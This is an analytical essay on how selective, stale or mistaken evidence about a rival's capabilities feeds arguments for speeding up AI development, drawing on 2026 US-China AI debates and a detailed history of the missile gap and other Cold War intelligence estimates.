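# Selective and outdated capability evidence in arguments for speeding up AI

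## How a capability estimate becomes an argument for speed

An acceleration argument holds that a country or company should develop artificial intelligence (AI) faster, or with fewer limits, because of what a rival can do or soon will. Politicians, officials and AI companies often make such arguments. American speakers usually name China as the rival, and Chinese speakers make the same case about the United States. Many Americans reasoned similarly in the late 1950s, when they wanted more missiles because they believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. The strength of an acceleration argument depends partly on the evidence about the rival. Speakers often choose that evidence because it suits them, or keep using it after it is out of date.

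Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Some developers sell access to a model without releasing its weights (its trained parameters), while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Many people who speak of an AI race see the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

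On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees published the results of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) described the inquiry as partly a test of whether American firms must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In the foreword, published with the full text (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, above all cybersecurity. Their main evidence was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had reported in September that the model could build complete software attacks on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.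 The chairmen's first recommendation was to build an American alternative. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, agreed that the United States should "kickstart" its own open-weight development.

By the chairmen's own dates, the lag in cybersecurity was about five months, close to the six they rejected. Their objection was mainly to the word "safely". They were alarmed that anyone can now download a model with dangerous skills, which would be alarming at almost any distance from the frontier.

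### The four steps

Written out in full, the reasoning from a rival's progress to a faster pace runs like this:

1. An estimate: the rival can now do such and such.
2. A projection: on its present trend, the rival will soon draw level or pull ahead.
3. A claim about the stakes: falling behind would be very costly.
4. A remedy: going faster is the way to avoid that cost.

Speakers often compress the whole argument into a sentence. Magnier (2026), in *US must act quickly to counter China's growing tech progress, lawmakers told*, reported analysts' advice that Washington should slow China's momentum and speed up American advances now, or fall well behind. The same month, Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reported a similar warning about China from an academic, who said the country must overhaul its innovation system or risk a decline in power that could even affect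 its leverage over Taiwan.

Capability evidence directly supports only the estimate, and even that can vary widely depending on which measure a speaker uses and in which week. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an index on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, about 28 percent lower. By then, new American models had come out, and the firm behind the index had also changed its method.

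Past scores can show a trend, which gives the projection some support, but they cannot show that the causes of the trend will persist. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* recounts how Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, by early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of a Chinese lab, replied that it would not take that long. Then Washington made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American labs cracked down on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented foreign computing supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, so tighter enforcement puts more than two-fifths of the supply at risk. Extending the previous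 year's trend in scores would not have accounted for these restrictions. But the large Chinese companies have stockpiles, and middlemen may find chips to lease elsewhere, so a confident forecast of Chinese decline is not much more reliable.

Benchmark scores don't measure how much it would matter if a country fell behind in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He may be right, but his claim is about how AI turns into economic and military power, and it needs its own evidence. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) doubts that anyone has a good account of how that happens. In RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), Christopher Mouton listed the "gaps" that Americans were then worrying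 about, including a hypersonic missile gap, a cobalt gap and an "agility gap". He urged policymakers to work out which of these have real consequences for security before responding to all of them.

The claim that speeding up would help is the least examined step in the argument. Even if the rival is close, is gaining, and would do great harm by winning, it doesn't follow that speed helps, because the follower also learns from the leader's progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. On those figures, if American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on American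 computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates depend on how much Chinese labs gain from following, but they are enough to show that the case for speed needs an argument at this step.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, takes the remedy apart further. The case for dropping safety rules in order to win needs three premises: that a lead gained this way will last, that the rules cost a lot of speed, and that racing without them makes the country safer on balance. Abiri thinks all three are false. Against the first, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so that any lead bought with deregulation would soon be gone. Advocates of speed cite shrinking gaps of just this kind as a reason to hurry. The number is compatible with both conclusions, which means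 that other premises are doing the work. (The index scores of November 2026 also suggest that gaps can widen again, a possibility that counts against Abiri's use of the trend as much as anyone's.)

People can argue for speed whether they estimate that a rival is close or far behind. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would permit pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Nobody had a clear answer. An estimate of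 the rival's capability is not really a premise of the argument if no estimate would change the speaker's conclusion.

### The companion claim about danger at home

Many acceleration arguments also depend on the premise that the speaker's own side does not yet have systems dangerous enough to justify delay. Speakers often leave this premise unstated. Without it, a listener could accept all four steps and still prefer to wait, believing that building the system quickly is more dangerous than coming second.

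Trump made the claim in the same remarks, saying that people who warn about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen". Bessent has also made both claims together. In an interview with Axios, he criticized industry figures who raise existential risks without offering solutions, and said that the United States could not let the Chinese get past it. El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, reported the interview under a headline calling the warnings exaggerated and unhelpful.

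The two claims are in some tension, because the technology has to be powerful enough that losing the race would be a catastrophe, yet controllable enough that hurrying is safe. Both can be true, since a technology could decide the balance of power and still be easy to control. But evidence about a rival's models cannot show that hurrying is safe. That requires tests of the speaker's own models and the safeguards around them. Some speakers don't claim that hurrying is safe. They grant the danger and argue that winning is the best way to manage it, as Trump also did in September. They then need to explain why the winner would be able to make the technology safe.

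### Selective, stale, mistaken and false

An invented example helps distinguish four faults. Suppose that in January an independent tester runs the best model from country A and the best from country B on ten benchmarks. B's model trails A's by 2 points on two benchmarks and by 15 points on the other eight, an average gap of 12.4 points.

A minister in A has the full results and tells parliament that B is "within two points on important tests". The statement is accurate, but it leads listeners to believe that the gap is about a sixth of its real size. This is selective evidence, which is true evidence that a speaker presents without other available evidence that would change the conclusion.

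By October A has a new model and the average gap has grown to 20 points. A columnist still writes that B is 12.4 points behind. That is stale evidence, meaning evidence that was sound when someone gathered it but no longer describes the thing it is cited for. The columnist may have no idea that it is stale. (Somebody who knows the October figure and prefers the January one commits both faults at once.)

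Honest error is different from selective or outdated evidence. Suppose the tester accidentally ran an old version of B's model in January, and the true average was 5 points. Everyone who quoted all ten results that month was wrong, but they left nothing out and the figure was new. Lying is also different, as when a minister who has read the results announces that B is 3 points ahead.

The line between selection and lying can be hard to draw because it depends on what the speaker meant listeners to believe. Selection itself is easier to establish, because later readers can often check the record for what other evidence was available at the time. Selection is unusually easy with AI. Lewis observes that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that "artful selection" can support any story. He cites figures that put the United States ahead in researchers and private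 investment, then studies suggesting that China may lead in investment in AI startups.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Selective or outdated evidence can produce it, but so can exaggerating the stakes, even when the capability figures are accurate. Whether a claim inflated a threat depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how events turned out. During the Second World War, American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* recounts that Hitler decided in June 1942 against a crash program, which his advisers thought would take three to four years. The scientists' fear was mistaken, but the article judges that they were right to go ahead, given how little they could know about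 the German effort. It would be unfair to call their honest error threat inflation.

### What counts as evidence of capability

Capability evidence records what a system does when someone runs it, such as its test scores, the tasks it finishes, and the attacks it can carry out. Arguments for acceleration often substitute something else. Qian argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and that they treat examples as representative of the whole field.

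Intentions are the weakest of these. When OpenAI advised the US government on its AI plans in March 2025, it warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri). Determination is a reason to watch a rival closely, but it doesn't show how far the rival has got, and governments announce goals they never reach.

Inputs such as money, chips, electricity and researchers are better evidence, since no one can build a frontier model without them, but plenty of one input does not make up for a shortage of another. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people cite this as a reason it will win. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and that Chinese labs are limited by the supply of advanced chips and memory, which extra power cannot replace. A forecast that Chinese models will fall behind because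 chips are short is also an inference from inputs and calls for the same caution. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have trained powerful models on a fraction of the computing power of their American rivals.

Single examples mislead because speakers rarely pick them at random. Two prominent AI researchers who returned from the United States, Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu, now hold senior posts at Chinese companies, and people cite them as proof that talent is returning to China. Qian counters with a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. A striking demonstration may also be fake. The Bulletin cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings for the point that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries may then spend heavily to copy a capability that never existed.

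A single example can be enough, however, to show that something exists. The Zhipu model is one model with one kind of skill, so it would be poor evidence that China has caught up in AI generally. But if the developer's test was sound, it is good evidence that a dangerous tool is available for download. The popularity of Chinese models in America, which the House inquiry also documented, is harder to interpret. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), so heavy use of the Chinese ones may reflect price more than quality.

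### Seven questions

The same questions apply to every acceleration argument, whether it concerns Soviet missiles in 1957 or Chinese AI models in late 2026:

- What exactly did the speaker claim about the rival?
- What evidence was available at the time, including evidence in the hands of people who disagreed?
- What did the speaker leave out?
- How old was the evidence when the speaker used it?
- Who stood to gain if listeners believed the claim?
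- What did governments or companies do as a result?
- What proved true?

Estimates of a rival's capability can be too low as well as too high. People who want to slow down, or to show that export controls are working, have reasons to prefer figures that make a rival look far behind. An outdated figure that shows a comfortable lead is as misleading as one that shows a narrow lead. The House chairmen complained that Americans had gone on assuming a safe lead after, in their view, it had disappeared. They recalled that Congress had received a warning about the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, years before it had to find $5 billion to remove their products from American networks.

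## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many American politicians, officers and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. In 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have about 150 ICBMs ready to fire by the middle of 1961, but they had four by then.

The belief in a missile gap drew on National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies, in which individual agencies can record dissents. The estimates were secret at the time, but the CIA and the State Department have since published many of them, so anyone can now compare what the agencies told the president with what politicians told voters.

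### The bomber gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier scare about bombers. On July 13, 1955, American attachés at an air display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet long-range bomber, and Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice that many. According to Fred Kaplan's history of the episode, a chapter of which Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the analysts then projected future production, using captured German aerial photographs to work out the factory's floor space. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its output would rise with practice as it did in American aircraft plants, and that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. In 1956 the agencies predicted 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. The number was easy to believe because American targeting studies suggested the Soviets would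 need about 500 bombers for the attack the analysts assumed they were planning.

Edward Proctor's economic staff at the CIA found the error by studying the bombers' tail numbers. Photographs showed Bisons with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so it was producing about half as many as the Air Force thought. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, writes that the projections of 1955 to 1957 went as high as 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers.

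Kaplan argues that the agencies gave up the bomber forecast only when they had something to replace it with. In August 1957 the Soviets announced a successful ICBM test, and in October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. They now seemed to have switched from bombers to missiles, so nobody had to reconsider whether the Soviets wanted a huge force aimed at America. On Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence even kept the same number, 500, for missiles as it had for bombers.

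### Sputnik and the 500 missiles

Kaplan's story may be a little too neat, but the agencies themselves admitted that the number had little basis. *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957), completed that December, projected that the Soviets would field their first 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10. A note explained that the agencies had "arbitrarily defined" 10 missiles as a first capability and 500 as a substantial one.

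In August 1958, US intelligence agencies moved their date for 500 Soviet ICBMs back to 1961 or 1962 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (State Department). They warned more plainly this time that the figures measured what the Soviets were able to build and did "not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". They also said they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. The United States planned to have only 65 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, by 1961. People who set 500 beside 65 were comparing Soviet capacity with American plans.

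The agencies had forecast more accurately before Sputnik. Garthoff points out that from 1954 until March 1957 they expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. A CIA brief of December 11, 1957, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, records the change to mid-1958 or mid-1959. The new evidence was genuine, since the Soviets had launched four large rockets from a new range in Kazakhstan, two of them carrying satellites. But four launches could show only that the rocket worked, and gave analysts almost no evidence of how many more the Soviets would build. The intelligence deputy of the Joint Staff even doubted that ICBM testing had properly begun, because the first two launches looked to him like rehearsals for the satellites.

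On February 5, 1959, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, which the existing evidence had not shown. *Closing the Missile Gap*, the CIA's internal history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. The analysts had some reason to believe him, because they had noted in 1957 that Soviet announcements of this kind usually reflected real achievements, and the announcements about the test and the satellites had been true.

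### The estimates and the later count

In February 1960 the agencies began to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets probably would deploy, rather than how many they could. They also began to count missiles on launchers, because a missile in storage is not an immediate threat. The first two rows of the table therefore count missiles, and the rest count launchers. A dash means an agency gave no separate figure. The last column gives the number American intelligence later established, as Parkinson and Potter report it.

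| Date of estimate | Projected for | Main or CIA estimate | Army and Navy | State Department | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 | – | – | – | 4 to 38 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | – | – | – | 4 to 38 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | about 140 | towards 200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | – | – | 640 | 91 |
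| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 150–200 | 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 400–700 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | 75–125 | at least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 200–450 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | – | – | about 50 | 4 (mid-1961) |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | – | – | about 250 | 91 |

The Air Force's estimates were usually the furthest off, but before June 1961 every agency's were far too high. In February 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 35 times as many launchers in mid-1961 as they turned out to have. Kaplan dates the two services' estimate of 50 to that month, but they adopted it only in August. The Army and Navy do deserve credit for being the first to lower their estimates.

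### Estimating what nobody could see

In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (State Department, 1960), analysts first calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of crippling the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers. Only a crash program could produce that many, and the analysts saw no sign of one, so they settled on 140 to 200, which seemed to fit the steady pace of Soviet testing. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the range assumed the output of one plant and the high end the output of two. None of this reasoning used a count of launchers outside the test range.

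By August the analysts trusted the method less. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (State Department), they conceded that direct evidence was insufficient and that their calculations of Soviet needs varied too much to rely on. They instead sketched three possible Soviet programs, and the agencies chose among them. The CIA's director chose the middle one, the Air Force the largest, and the Army and Navy the smallest. The State Department and the Joint Staff fell between the CIA and the Air Force. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the resulting forecasts for mid-1961 were 150 launchers from the CIA's director, 200 from the Air Force, and 50 from the Army and Navy. The agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter think served the short-term interests of the individual services.

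Meanwhile, signs that the Soviet program was small had been accumulating. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 when it met again in August. By April 1960 a working group had looked at about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and concluded that the force in the estimates would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so they could have missed the sites, but that did not explain why nobody had noticed such a large construction effort.

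The agencies disagreed about how to interpret this. The Air Force thought that American intelligence was missing the evidence. The Army's intelligence chief replied in a footnote that the lack of evidence was itself significant, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The CIA sided with the Air Force on this point. In a 1968 paper that the agency filed in *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (CIA, 1970), Howard Stoertz recalled the estimators' view that missiles could have been deployed even though there was no firm evidence of it. They were right, since most of the country was still unsearched. But 400 launchers would have left many more traces than 40, so finding none should have counted heavily against the larger forecasts, even if it could not rule out a small force.

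Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing of February 1961, which the CIA filed with Stoertz's paper. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the threat was too serious to leave them out. According to Garthoff, such estimates reflected analysts' belief that an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would only make the country buy more insurance than it needed.

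### Who heard which figures

The Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missile strength, since a large Soviet force justified a large American one. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so they had an interest in low ones. Kaplan writes that this was partly why few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously. But since every service had a stake, discounting estimates by motive would have meant discounting all of them.

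People outside government mostly heard the high figures. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts, reported to President Eisenhower that a surprise attack could destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. Kaplan notes that its members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile estimates. The Air Force also used the advice selectively, taking up proposals to disperse the bombers and keep some in the air, which strengthened its case for more planes, but resisting underground shelters, which might have weakened that case.

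After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's analysts therefore missed the later reductions and most of the dissents, and most of them had no way of finding out that their evidence was selective and outdated. Its strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500. They did not know that some agencies would soon be forecasting 50.

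Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, was preparing to run for president. He got his information about Soviet missiles from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who now worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. In August 1958 the two men told Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, that his staff was hiding Soviet missile tests. The CIA had counted six ICBM tests, and Lanphier had heard of many more. Dulles ordered a check, which found nothing to support Lanphier. His informants had most likely included tests of shorter-range missiles.

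Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction, though, between the count of Soviet missile tests and the forecast of Soviet deployments. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had held six was not about to deploy 100. He concluded that the CIA had undercounted the tests, but its count was correct and the error was in the forecast.

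When the agencies did lower their forecast, they had trouble persuading the Senate. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. A week later Dulles testified at a hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson, who asked why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the CIA also had new evidence, but the committees' special counsel, Edwin Weisl, cross-examined him until the hearing ended. Parkinson and Potter call it the roughest hearing of the controversy.

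John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to the Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, Dulles briefed Kennedy and Johnson on the competing estimates that July. If so, Kennedy knew during the campaign that the experts disagreed. But he had a basis for claiming a gap, because the main estimate still showed the Soviets with at least twice as many ICBMs in 1961 as the United States had planned. That estimate had not changed substantially by election day, according to Stoertz's paper.

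A candidate could not quote secret documents, but he could have said that the agencies were divided and that missiles were only part of the military balance. In February 1960 all the agencies except the Air Force judged that even 400 to 500 Soviet launchers would not give the Soviet Union "decisive military superiority", because American bombers on alert, aircraft carriers and submarines could still strike back.

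### What Eisenhower knew

Since 1956 the CIA had been flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union. Few people outside the intelligence agencies knew about it, and nobody in Congress did. On August 29, 1958, Symington told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew, but he did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. To answer his critics properly, he would have had to reveal that American planes were secretly crossing Soviet territory.

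The earlier bomber gap gave Eisenhower another reason for doubt. Kaplan recounts that the president asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of it. Goodpaster read the old estimates and found that they had assumed a second bomber factory that the Soviets never built. After that, Eisenhower felt secure in resisting the new alarm about a missile gap.

But Eisenhower had no proof, and the photographs he was keeping secret would not have settled the argument. As Bird and Bird explain, the U-2 photographed the test ranges well but never covered most of the areas where the Soviets might have put missiles. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 sent to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, in the north, and the overflights ended. Eisenhower's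 judgment still turned out to be better than the estimates he had been given.

### Corona and the correction

In August 1960, Corona, a secret American satellite program, returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union. That mission produced more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. In December, a second successful mission photographed an ICBM site.

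Other evidence also suggested that the Soviets had few ICBMs. All the forecasts had assumed that they would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. It was a good space rocket but an awkward weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long. In October 1960 a different missile exploded on the test range and killed the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Over the following months analysts worked out that the Soviets were already testing a replacement for the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and had practically no ICBMs.

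According to the Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort. In June, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961) still gave a main estimate of 50 to 100 launchers. The analysts had reasonably good evidence for two to four groups of launch sites but estimated that there were 10 to 15, so most of the estimated force consisted of sites they thought they had missed.

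That summer, satellite photographs covered more of the suspected areas and showed no missile sites in many of them. On September 21, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), the agencies cut the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. They now had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas. They concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a better missile. The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap in print, published the leaked main finding.

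The same estimate confirmed another threat that had attracted much less attention. The Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The new forecast of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers for mid-1963 also held up. In October of that year, a further *National Intelligence Estimate* (State Department) put the number in operation at 105 to 120.

### What the United States built anyway

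Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND strategist who later advised the government on nuclear war, wrote in his memoir that the 1961 estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats his account in its warning about AI races, and argues that the false gap led the United States to rush needlessly to build ICBMs. Ellsberg was right that the United States was ahead, but he misreported the estimate. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBMs, and the count of four came later. By that estimate, the American lead was between less than two to one and four to one, well short of the ten to one he gives.

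The claim about the sprint is partly right. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet test and Sputnik led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Alarming estimates must have made it easier to find the money. Even so, the events that set off the rush were real. Stoertz's paper argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but that Soviet successes in rocketry caused it. (The CIA had its own reasons to prefer that explanation.)

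A false belief about Soviet missile numbers less convincingly explains the size of the force the United States eventually built, because the build-up continued after the intelligence agencies had corrected the error. The September 1961 estimate that corrected it also included a forecast that the United States would keep adding missile sites hardened against attack. Kaplan's history suggests other causes, including the Air Force's pursuit of a larger budget, which did not depend on any particular estimate.

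In an influential article of January 1959, Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued that what mattered was how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack, not how the missile totals compared. Kaplan points out that Wohlstetter had also relied on the inflated estimates, but his argument for missiles that could survive an attack did not depend on their being right. Official expectations also supported building more missiles. Even in September 1961, the agencies believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs and could add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963. The Soviets eventually built a force as large as the Air Force had feared, but they did not pass its forecast for 1966 until 1971.

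Belief in the missile gap probably brought some American missiles into service sooner, but it explains much less about how many the country ended up with. In the spring of 1963, Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the missile gap because he wanted to know how the mistake had happened.

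## Estimates that were too low, and the Team B exercise of 1976

American intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet Union both before and after the missile gap, though that episode left many Americans believing that the agencies always exaggerated Soviet strength.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that the forecast had become less accurate as analysts studied the question. In October 1946, with very little evidence, they had expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they thought it doubtful that the Soviets could have one before 1953. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, notes that CIA analysts were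 still repeating the 1953 date three weeks after the test, while other American experts were studying its fallout.

The forecast depended mainly on uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and analysts assumed that Western export controls were keeping out the equipment needed to process lower-grade ore. In fact the Soviets were using such ore, some of it only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

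The CIA had evidence of this. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. Within weeks the factory was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The analysts knew about the calcium, but they wrote in June 1947 that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a project of that size. They could equally have concluded that their ore estimate was wrong.

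The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside that project and knew from the start that a bomb would work. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, trusted the geological data because it seemed solid, and were less used to reports from secret informants.

That October, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the forecast. The committee's chairman read out the most probable date, which was almost four years too late.

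Within a year the estimates were too high. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 atomic bombs, but according to Garthoff they had no stockpile of ready weapons. NSC 68, the government report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending, used an estimate that the Soviets would have 200 bombs by mid-1954. The agencies soon raised that to 245. Burr writes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. Still, the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly years before it expected to, and Burr thinks that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

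### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

In April 1965, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. The Soviets then had about 200 ICBMs. By 1972 they had about 1,600 ICBM silos finished or under construction, more than the United States had.

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) used this record to attack a popular theory of the arms race. According to the theory, Americans always overestimated Soviet plans, built weapons to match the imaginary threat, and so drove the Soviets to build more. Wohlstetter collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the Posture Statements, in which secretaries of defense presented their programs to Congress each year. Each forecast had a low and a high figure. The Soviets deployed more than the high figure in 42 cases and stayed within the range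 in the other nine.

For ICBMs, the middle of the forecast range averaged two-thirds of the eventual number. This ratio overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because many of the launchers they included already existed or were under construction and were visible to satellites. When Wohlstetter excluded those launchers, he found that the Soviets had added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle forecast.

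His choice of forecasts affects these results, though some of his choices matter less than others. He preferred the Posture Statements to the secret National Intelligence Estimates because the secretary used them to justify actual weapons programs, and because the secretary had said that their high figures exceeded the highest in the intelligence estimates. Garthoff's review of those estimates shows the same error:

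| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

By 1964 even the Air Force was forecasting too few Soviet ICBMs. It expected 600 to 900 by 1970, whereas in June 1961 it had forecast up to 1,450 by 1966.

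Wohlstetter also left out short-term forecasts, which mostly involved counting launchers already under construction and were on average within 3 percent of the truth. That is reasonable, since he was studying how officials judged what they could not yet see. Starting in 1962 is more questionable, because it excludes the missile gap, the largest overestimate of the period, though he did discuss it separately. The errors in the 51 forecasts are also not independent, because two secretaries made all of the forecasts and often repeated much the same assumption about the same Soviet program.

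The low estimates rested on the assumption that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Many American strategists thought about 200 were enough, since that many could destroy a country's main cities, and they supposed that Soviet planners agreed. Whenever the Soviets passed the expected level, commentators found a new reason to expect them to stop soon. Wohlstetter noticed that people attributed pauses in construction to a change of policy when the cause may have been winter weather or the arrival of a better missile.

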